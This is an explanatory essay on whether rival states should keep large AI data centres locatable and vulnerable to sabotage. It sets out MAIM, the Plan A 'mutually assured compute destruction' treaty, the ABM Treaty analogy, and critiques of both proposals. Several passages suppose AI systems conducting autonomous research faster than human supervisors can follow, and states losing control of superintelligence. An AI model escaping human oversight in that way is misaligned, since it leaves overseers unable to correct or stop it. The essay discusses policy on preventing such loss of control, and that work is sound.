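# Keeping AI data centres visible and open to attack: the case for it and the security costs

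## Why large AI data centres matter to rival states

An AI data centre is a building, or a cluster of neighbouring buildings, filled with AI chips, where companies develop AI models and run them for customers. The largest sites can draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average. Since 2025, strategists have argued over what states should do about them. Some want the sites to stay easy to find and possible for a rival state to disable, so that no country can get far ahead in AI in secret. Others want governments to defend, scatter or hide them. Much of the argument draws on nuclear deterrence theory.

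### What the buildings contain, and why they are so big

The chips sit in cabinets called racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and uses over 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat. Most sites also have a substation and rows of backup generators.

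The chips are used mainly to train AI models and to run them for users. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, the chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat. Thousands of chips share the work of each step and must exchange results as they go, so developers pack them close together. Running the finished model leaves the weights unchanged. Each copy needs a modest group of chips and can work independently, so this job is easy to divide among sites. The two jobs now overlap somewhat, because developers do part of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, and much of that work consists of running the model. In either case, the weights are the valuable product, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

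Analysts call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. To compare different chips, they convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. xAI trained Grok 4, a 2025 model, with about 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do that many. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, could do them in about two days at its theoretical peak speed, though real training runs fall well short of peak. In late November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cost also limits who can build such sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment,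 about two-thirds of it for servers and networks.

The compute behind leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which pushes developers towards giant sites. A developer could spread a training run across several sites and use spare power at each, but a single site needs fewer permits and has fewer network links that can fail. Epoch AI guessed in its guide that single-site training would remain the norm for about two years, though it called this far from clear. A giant data centre does not prove that a giant training run is under way, because one site can run many jobs at once for several users, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes.

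### Why a rival might fear another state's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, is an influential account of why states may fear a rival's progress in AI. It argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and that the system endangers everyone if the state loses control. Other states therefore have reason to be afraid when a rival gets close to superintelligence, even without knowing which outcome is likelier.

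*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two degrees of dominance that a state might gain through AI. In the first, the state has weapons that let it overpower its rivals, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, but their nuclear forces still deter it. In the second, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, even nuclear weapons no longer protect those rivals, because AI has found the submarines and mobile launchers that carry them or has made missile defence work. Rivals also fear economic dominance, which would come more slowly. If AI systems can do most work, a country's output will depend on how many chips it has to run them on.

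The concern about losing control of AI rests mainly on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped research up only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year, and human supervisors might not keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state which ran such a process as fast as it could would probably lose control of it. They also worry about how much risk a state would accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk above ten per cent. The rival state would share that risk without having agreed to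 it.

Apart from their use in training, large data centres matter to rival states because compute limits how many artificial researchers can run. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites an estimate that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. That estimate is a modelling judgement, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The critique also acknowledges that scarce compute might prevent a software-driven explosion altogether.

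In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a lead in AI would bring domination. They argue that it is in no state's interest to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best people in every cognitive field. But they still list preventive war among the dangers, because a state that merely believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues give precedents from the nuclear age: Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

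Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. If neither state races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The two philosophers reject this as a description of the real situation, partly because a state can influence whether its opponent races. Still, the game shows the purpose of a threat against data centres. If a state that raced alone could expect to lose its data centres, it would get less than 4, and if it got less than 3, it would no longer gain by racing while the other held back.

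### Located, inspected, disabled, robbed

Calling a data centre "exposed" could mean that outsiders can locate it, inspect it, disable it or steal from it. Inspecting it means learning what its chips are doing, and the main thing to steal is its model weights. Visibility covers locating and inspecting, which are separate questions. Vulnerability is how easily another state could disable the site, by any means.

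Suppose the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre puts the chips deep under rock, secures the networks well and refuses all visitors. The chillers still have to stand in the open air, so a foreign government can locate the site from satellite pictures, but it can do nothing more.

If the owner of a large AI data centre kept its location secret, which would be very hard at that size, but let foreign inspectors read tamper-proof records from its chips, the inspectors would know what the site was computing without knowing where it was.

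Disabling the site does not require knowing where it is or what it is computing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless a distant authority keeps renewing their licence. If our imagined site used such chips, the authority could shut it down by withholding the renewal, but would gain no weights by doing so. Weights can also be stolen without anyone locating or disabling the site. An employee who sells a copy leaves every machine running, and the buyer may not know where the machines are or have any way to stop them.

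Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights secured against terrorists and other rogue actors, but want the data centres left open to sabotage by states. Barnett and Scher (2025) see a difficulty in this. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they write that mutual threats of sabotage work only if security is strong enough to stop models spreading to non-state groups but weak enough for states to watch and interfere with one another's projects. The range of security levels that meets both conditions may be narrow, because a spy who can read a developer's messages to judge its progress may also be close to being able to steal the weights.

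### Who might intervene

It also matters who intervenes. A home government can legally order a company to register its chips, admit inspectors or switch a system off, so it does not need a building that foreign forces can destroy. The think tank IFP, in a 2026 report on automated AI research, recommends government action at home and also asks Washington to prepare verification measures (ways of checking that a state keeps its commitments) through its AI dialogue with China. But domestic regulation would do little to reassure a rival if the home government were itself racing, as in the "US National Project" that Barnett and Scher describe, in which the American government hurries to build advanced AI and establish control over its development worldwide.

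A rival state can spy on a data centre, sabotage it covertly, launch an open cyberattack, or carry out physical strikes like those that hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026. Each option is harder to deny than the one before and more likely to bring retaliation.

Parties that enforce a treaty may use some of the same means as a rival state, but the target state has agreed in advance to the rule and to the consequences of breaking it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Rivals can also be enforcers, since a treaty might give China and the United States each the right to destroy the other's data centres after a violation. This would differ from sabotage because the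 two countries would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, and inspections would show whether one had taken place.

### Nuclear deterrence and the ABM Treaty

A large nuclear arsenal does not by itself deter an attack. If an enemy can destroy most of the bombs on the ground in a surprise strike, both sides have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in the late 1950s in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that a state must be able to strike back after it has been hit to deter an attack. Strategists call weapons that could survive an attack and be used to strike back second-strike forces.

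Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, made the idea official policy under the name "assured destruction". His standard, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, was an unmistakable ability to destroy the attacker "as a viable society", even after absorbing a surprise first strike. When both sides have that ability, there is mutual assured destruction (MAD), which depends on protecting the weapons. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara interpreted the new Soviet missiles in hardened and dispersed silos as an attempt to secure a force that could retaliate, and he wanted American planners to take that aim into account.

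An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. If one worked well enough to protect a whole country, and not only its weapons, that country could attack without fearing retaliation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records a speech in which McNamara predicted an arms race: if the United States built a heavy system across the country, the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel it out.

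The two governments eventually agreed to limit their own missile defences by signing the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972. The Department of State (1972) explained to President Nixon that neither side could build a nationwide defence or the base for one. Each could defend one area around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The United States had to abandon a complex it was already building in Montana. Each side verified compliance by its own means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's means or hide things from them. A joint commission dealt with doubtful cases.

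Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the strategic reason to Congress that June. He said a limit on defences would also weaken the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles, in remarks that appear in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The parties later cut the allowance to one area each, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002 after the United States withdrew, according to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation.

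Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty as a model for leaving data centres undefended. It does show that two hostile states can agree to remain vulnerable and keep to the agreement for decades, but it is an imperfect model for AI. The superpowers left their cities open to attack but kept protecting their missiles, whereas the AI proposals would leave the strategic project itself open to attack. The treaty was also easier to verify, because satellites could photograph missile launchers and large radars, and their purpose was clear from the images. Photographs of a data centre's chillers show roughly how much computing the site can do, but not what it is computing.

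### The four positions

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states can already sabotage one another's AI projects and should keep it that way as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead use a US–China agreement to keep data centres vulnerable. It published its proposal, Plan A, in July 2026 as the scenario *AI 2040*. The plan would delay superintelligence to about 2040 and let each side destroy data centres that the other has built since the deal.

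*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues for protecting data centres rather than leaving them exposed. It treats vulnerability to physical attack, supply-chain tampering and espionage as a weakness for the United States to fix. Others argue that exposed data centres would not keep the peace. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage, and Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a violator's data centres if it expected to lose its own in return.

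## The case for leaving data centres open to attack as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival AI project that looks close to giving its owner dominance. They predict that states will behave this way, and they advise governments to accept it, to leave their own large data centres open to such attacks, and to agree on rules that would keep an attack from growing into a war.

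### Why the standoff might already exist

The prediction starts from the fear described earlier, that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival kept control of it. The leading state could promise to use its AI peacefully to reassure others, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that anyone would believe the promise. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, they write that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia. They expect the leading state's allies to be alarmed too, because even a sincere promise would not remove the danger of losing control.

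Waiting to see what the leader does would also be risky. Hendrycks and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think the leader's main advantage would be how fast it could invent and field new weapons, rather than any single weapon. A rival that waited for the first one might have little time before the next. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that a decisive lead is unlikely because the United States and China are only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one, and that the leading developers are planning for it. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

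Hendrycks and Khoja think governments are unlikely to miss this until it is too late, because intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and they don't need a theory of superintelligence to do so. This is good evidence that states will have the means of sabotage ready, but weaker evidence that a political leader would order an attack.

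The prediction also depends on sabotage being easier than defence. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that burying one would add years and great expense. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attacker needs only one of these weaknesses, so the owner has to fix them all. Protection also takes money and time that competitors are spending on research, so a well-defended project risks falling behind.

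Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these premises that MAIM is already the default condition. In their view, a government considering a bid for dominance has to expect somebody to disable its project before it is finished. This requires no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation. They expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, much as mutual assured destruction restrained the nuclear powers.

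The strength of this deterrent depends on what a state loses if its project fails. In the racing game described earlier, a state gets 3 if both sides hold back and 4 if it races alone. If those numbers are treated as real amounts, and a rival disables a racing project with probability *p*, leaving its owner with *d*, then racing alone is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *dp* on average. This is less than 3 whenever *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *d*). If a disabled project leaves the owner with nothing, any chance of sabotage above 25 per cent deters it. If *d* is 2, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. If *d* is 3, because the owner ends up no worse off than if it had never raced, even certain sabotage gives it no reason to hold back. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise this last possibility, objecting that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged.

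### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe five levels of action, each more open and more dangerous than the one below.

1. **Espionage.** Agencies find out what a rival's project is doing. States need no special provocation for this.
2. **Covert sabotage.** If the intelligence points to a bid for dominance, a state secretly slows or spoils the project. The comparison is with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel.
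3. **Overt cyberattack.** If secret methods prove too weak, a state disrupts the project in a way that the victim will recognise as an attack.
4. **Physical strikes on data centres.** Some leaders might consider these if cyberattacks failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that strikes would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** In dire circumstances, a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or moves on to the steps that military planners already have for other conflicts.

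The top level matters even if nobody reaches it. Rehman and colleagues suggest that a government that stands to lose only its AI project may gamble. If it also stands to lose other military or economic assets, a failed bid would do it more harm, and *d* in the calculation above falls. But the same threat means that a dispute about data centres could lead to war.

A state moves up this ladder when the step below has failed. It takes the first step in response to a rival's conduct, and the main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. This could drive an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from research in which AI merely assists people. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves.

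The trigger is therefore an activity, which pictures of a data centre do not show. A state that can locate the building but cannot learn what its computers are doing has to choose between attacking on suspicion and doing nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures meant to spare states that choice.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The authors doubt that the default condition will last by itself. They point out that the nuclear powers had to maintain mutual deterrence deliberately, most clearly by limiting missile defences in the ABM Treaty. For AI, they propose an equivalent formal understanding that states will not fortify large data centres, for example by building them deep underground. This would keep the sites vulnerable and so preserve each side's ability to stop the other.

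Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to renounce such fortification, even though they consider it extremely expensive and unwise, because a mere rumour of it could do harm. A government that believes its rival will soon have a data centre beyond reach has a motive to attack while it still can. An understanding would make such rumours less likely and give both sides grounds to ask about suspicious building work. It would work better for underground construction than for network security. An underground site on this scale would take years to dig and would be hard to conceal, whereas a company can make its networks much harder to penetrate without any change that a satellite could photograph.

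Data centres can be left vulnerable to methods other than missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their ability to disable AI projects through cyberattacks, so that they have less need to consider physical strikes. A joint off-switch would go further, because it would let states stop a project without breaking into its systems. Governments could create one by sharing control over renewals of the expiring chip licences described earlier.

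How much the switch deterred anyone would depend on the conditions for using it. Suppose China and the United States shared control of a switch for each other's largest sites. If both had to agree to a shutdown, a state that broke the rules could veto its own. If either could act alone, the deterrent would be strong, but a government could also switch off its rival's data centres during a trade dispute. Under either arrangement, the two countries would still need trust and some penalty for misuse.

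Inspections would improve visibility. The threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them, because the owner of a data centre may prefer admitting inspectors to being attacked on suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues take the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies as a model. NATO members and former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. Openness about data centres would similarly help states tell a destabilising project from an ordinary commercial service, which they could then leave alone. Flights would not be enough, though, and inspectors would need some access to a data centre's records or machines.

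That access is a problem for the host, since a human inspector who reads secret code cannot be made to forget it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors instead, which would examine code and commands inside the facility and send out only a verdict, such as whether the site is creating new destabilising models. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and think it could become more useful in the far future if developers need fewer chips or can spread them more widely. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that newer work on verification was early but promising.

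An AI inspector that gives only a one-word verdict could greatly reduce the secrecy problem, but the verdict would be only as reliable as the information the inspector received. Both governments would also have to trust the system, although each might suspect the other of tampering with it. The host would have to show that it had given the inspector complete records and was not doing the forbidden work in another hall or province.

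Two further measures mainly limit the damage if deterrence fails. One is to build large data centres in remote places, which Hendrycks and colleagues call city avoidance. They take the idea from the nuclear age, when the superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from large populations. A strike on an isolated data centre would kill fewer people, and the victim's government might find it easier to treat as an attack on a project rather than on the nation. Isolation could also make the threat more believable, since a leader unwilling to bomb a city might bomb a compound in a desert, though it would not make the building any easier to see or harder to protect. Developers do not follow this principle consistently. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

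The other measure is to declare the escalation ladder in advance. If each government explains which AI activities would bring which response, the victim of a cyberattack on a data centre is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. A declaration also helps deterrence directly, because a threat cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it. Under the proposal, each side's readiness to sabotage a dangerous project would be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it and knows that the other knows.

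### Open to rival states, closed to terrorists

As well as MAIM, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for nonproliferation, with the tightest possible control over who gets advanced chips and models. The two fit together because deterrence works on states that have something to lose and can weigh the risk. A terrorist group that has stolen the weights of a dangerous model may own no data centre worth threatening. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want destabilising AI to stay in the hands of states rational enough to be deterred.

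The proposed controls resemble those on nuclear material. Governments would keep records of advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, license their export, check their locations to catch diversion, and act against smugglers. Companies would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into their services to prevent customers from, for example, developing biological weapons. China and the United States could each run such a system among their own partners, even without friendly relations, since terrorists with a biological weapon would threaten both countries.

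A data centre could in principle meet both demands, because the two kinds of attacker have very different resources. Guards, staff vetting and well-maintained networks may stop a criminal gang but not the intelligence service of a great power. Barnett and Scher warn that the range of security levels that meets both demands may be narrow. It would narrow further if AI tools gave small groups the hacking skills that only states have had.

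Inspections and off-switches could avoid part of this problem. A rival would have less need of spies inside the company if it could learn what a site is doing from an agreed inspection, and less need of weak networks if it could stop the chips through a shared switch. The owner could then protect the weights much more strictly without escaping deterrence. Without such agreements, the rival depends on the same security holes that a thief might use, so MAIM's two aims conflict.

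Hendrycks and colleagues also do not ask states to stop building AI. The remaining part of their strategy is for the United States to stay competitive by making more advanced chips at home and adopting AI in its armed forces and economy. It now depends heavily on chip factories in Taiwan, which a Chinese invasion could cut off. Under their scheme, a country may have many large data centres and use them intensively, and gives up only the ability to use them for a bid for dominance that nobody else can stop.

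### What Hendrycks and Khoja clarified in September 2025

The name MAIM echoes MAD, which encouraged critics to judge the idea by the standards of nuclear deterrence. In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching aid and say that the argument rests on the features of AI itself. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens preemption, in which a state disables an AI project that it sees as an imminent danger. They compare this to American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

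This clarification answers the complaint that MAIM has no equivalent of the protected second-strike forces that nuclear deterrence depends on. But it also makes timing much more important, because preemption, unlike retaliation, has a deadline. A state must detect the project, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage before the forbidden activity produces a decisive advantage. David Abecassis had argued that automated research might take only days or weeks to get that far. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which they consider plenty of time. If the process proved too fast, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier limit with a wider margin of safety. No one has seen a full intelligence recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

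Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a saboteur need not be identified, because a government deciding whether to race will be deterred by the likelihood of losing the project, whoever causes the loss. This reasoning is sound for the initial decision, but it fits less well with their hope that early, limited attacks will signal that a state has crossed a line. If engineers mistake covert sabotage for a software fault, they receive no signal, and if they recognise it but blame the wrong country, the attack may start a quarrel with that country instead. To communicate through sabotage, a state would probably have to admit to it in private or move on to open attacks.

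In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. Even if a rival were determined to race at any cost, they argue, the threat would still affect how it raced. Because other states would tie their heaviest threats to fully automated research, the rival would have some reason to choose a slower and less risky method. If it protected its data centres instead, it would have less to spend on research. If it kept fortifying them while refusing inspections and negotiations, other states would have what Hendrycks and Khoja call "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. In practice, they believe, no state that expected such a response would race at all costs.

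Fortification was mainly a source of dangerous rumours in the original strategy, but in the reply it can also be evidence of hostile intent. That evidence would be ambiguous, because a company might strengthen its buildings against terrorists or in response to physical attacks on data centres elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja partly allow for this by considering fortification together with a refusal to talk or be inspected, which is a better sign of hostile intent than fortification alone.

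Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about red lines, the activities that would provoke sabotage. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, such as "AGI", are too empty to be useful in a threat. They would begin with an imprecise line around automated research and clarify it through continuing talks. The power-grid example is suggestive at best, since rivals may have held back for other reasons, and an attack on a grid is easier to recognise than a gradual change in how a company does its research.

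They also answer Rehman and colleagues' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". In their view, those words describe the attempt to gain total dominance, and other states could regard that attempt as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They concede that few people see building superintelligence this way today, but they expect opinion to change as officials understand the stakes. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

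MAIM's proponents argue that much of the danger critics attribute to it, such as an attack prompted by poor intelligence, comes from the AI race itself. States with weak AI programmes might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. A credible option of sabotage could therefore make war less likely by giving a frightened government something less drastic to do. This argument supports MAIM's prediction that states will be tempted to attack each other's data centres, but it is a weaker defence of the advice to leave them unprotected. Even if MAIM did not create that temptation, a government that followed its advice would still suffer the damage from a mistaken attack.

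Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja present the arrangement as temporary. The basic version requires no new treaty and relies on each state's own spying and sabotage. More stable versions add verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off a dangerous race "for some years" while governments move to the more stable versions, because a state worried about sabotage has a practical reason to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse.

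### Later versions of the idea

The idea that a lagging state might turn to sabotage has since appeared in more conventional security analysis. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state which had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That agrees with the preference for cyberattacks in *Superintelligence Strategy*, though the situation has never arisen. According to Wilkins, Stokes also wants the United States to prepare responses to Chinese progress that include military strikes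 on data centres. His advice is for the United States alone, whereas MAIM asks both rivals to accept the same exposure.

MAIM could also be extended to many states. In one scheme, an international organisation would gather most of the compute used for advanced AI at a few remote, monitored sites. A minority of its members, perhaps 30 per cent, could together trigger an off-switch, so that no single government could misuse it and no great power could veto its use. States capable of a physical strike would keep that option in case the organisation itself went wrong or a member took the chips for its own use.

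## The case for building vulnerability into an international agreement

MAIM relies on weaknesses that data centres already have and on each state's skill at sabotage, so a company that tightens its security can weaken the deterrent without breaking any promise. Plan A would replace this uncertain threat with a treaty under which China and the United States would each give the other a dependable way to destroy any data centres they build after signing. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

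Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the new scenario's argument: people cannot prevent superintelligence, but they can slow it down until the world is ready. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the new scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

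In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that it assumes American leaders make wise choices throughout, while every other government pursues its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. China therefore needs a selfish reason to sign, and the authors think it has one, because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The AI Futures Project concedes that this reason would weaken if China caught up, though the United States might then want a deal more.

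Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to be adopted. They put the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo from late July 2026. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. Accounts of the odds differ partly because he has revised them, and he discussed his reasons on a Lawfare podcast.

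Plan A also gives the agreement about an even chance of collapsing or badly degrading before 2040. Alexander points to the record of arms control. Russia and the United States kept their START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons going for decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Plan A therefore considers what state the world would be in on the day the agreement failed, and proposes MACD in response.

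### Declaring, moving and replacing the chips

The two governments would begin by declaring how many AI chips they had, where the chips were and how many more their factories were making. Each would let the other's inspectors check. Kokotajlo thinks this is practical because about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small company servers.

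The Chinese and US governments would also jointly control the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few can manufacture them. All of these firms are in China, the United States or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments would order them to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both sides would watch the factories.

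Declared chips would then go to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where monitoring equipment would let each side see what the other was computing. He expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo says governments could start without it by switching the chips off and sending people to check by touch that they were cold. That would be very expensive, because the chips would earn nothing while off.

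In the scenario, engineers avoid much of this cost by refitting existing data centres so they can serve customers but not carry out large training runs. All new training stops for about six months in 2029 while they do this, then resumes in data centres built to the treaty's rules. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost several billion dollars, and the rules would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

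Each country would keep regulating its own companies, with no world regulator above them. Developers would publish their training research so that foreign governments and rival companies could object to dangerous work as soon as it began. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when the two countries would pause development at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

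MACD applies to data centres built after the deal, which would soon hold nearly all of the world's compute. Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in storage, equal to what it had before signing, and its rival could not destroy this reserve.

### How growth in compute makes a breakdown more dangerous

Plan A would slow research but let the world keep making chips. If the agreement failed, the two countries would resume the race with far more hardware than they had when they stopped. In Kokotajlo's rough example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, even without advances in research.

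Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates from the plan's own growth rates that the world would have about 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030, or about fivefold. Three years at that rate multiply it by 10^2.1, or about 126, which Davidson rounds to 100. One more year at the same rate and six slower years, at 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude each, multiply it by roughly 100 again.

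The earlier estimate of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute comes from the AI Futures Project. If compute has grown by a factor *G*, the explosion speeds up by

5^(log₁₀ *G*).

For 2033, *G* is 100 and the speed-up is 5², or 25. An explosion that would have taken a year takes 365/25 days, or about two weeks. For 2040, *G* is 10,000 and the speed-up is 5⁴, or 625. The same explosion then takes about 14 hours.

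The 14-hour figure for 2040 is a rough estimate, which ranges from about five hours at the high end of the plan's growth rates for the later 2030s to about a day and a half at the low end. It depends more on the estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times faster. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, a one-year explosion would still take three months in 2033 and just over three weeks in 2040. A government might be able to respond in three weeks, but it could do very little in 14 hours unless it had prepared its response years earlier.

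Davidson calls the accumulated compute "dry tinder" and says that software adds to it. Companies would publish new techniques, and the countries in the deal would forbid the dangerous ones. A country that broke away could then apply all of them at once. More countries and companies would also be able to start a rapid explosion as chips and knowledge spread during the 2030s.

Plan A therefore proposes that the new data centres should not outlast the deal. Returning to the pre-deal position would give the two countries about a year to notice a race, argue about it and perhaps stop it. That would still be dangerous, but Kokotajlo much prefers it to a race lasting a month or less.

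### What would survive

Davidson's critique also gives the expected shares of compute. In the table, the world's 2040 total is 10,000 units, so the stored pre-deal chips amount to one unit.

| | Share in 2040 | Units in 2040 | Share of stored chips | Units left after destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 3,500 | 80% | 0.80 |
| China | 20% | 2,000 | 8% | 0.08 |
| Other countries | 45% | 4,500 | 12% | 0.12 |

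Everyone would lose more than 99.9 per cent of their compute, but their relative positions would change. The United States would have less than twice as much compute as China before the destruction and ten times as much afterwards. This may help persuade Washington to sign, because a breakdown would restore its old lead. It also gives Beijing a strong reason not to carry out its own threat.

The return to the old position would be incomplete in other ways. Ten years of published research would remain, so Chinese developers would know as much as American ones, and Davidson expects China would probably have caught up in chip technology too. A developer might also have copied its model weights out of a data centre before losing the site. Plan A would make that harder by giving each new site an outside connection so slow that, according to Alexander, copying the weights over it would take decades.

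Destroying chips would also achieve little if the owner could soon make more, and by the late 2030s robots might be able to build new chip factories very quickly. Plan A therefore places the factories and robots in special economic zones that the rival can also destroy. Davidson points out that a government that carried out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy. The plan is therefore far more drastic in 2040 than in 2031, when the new data centres would be a valuable industry but other work would depend on them less.

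### Why the authors would let compute grow anyway

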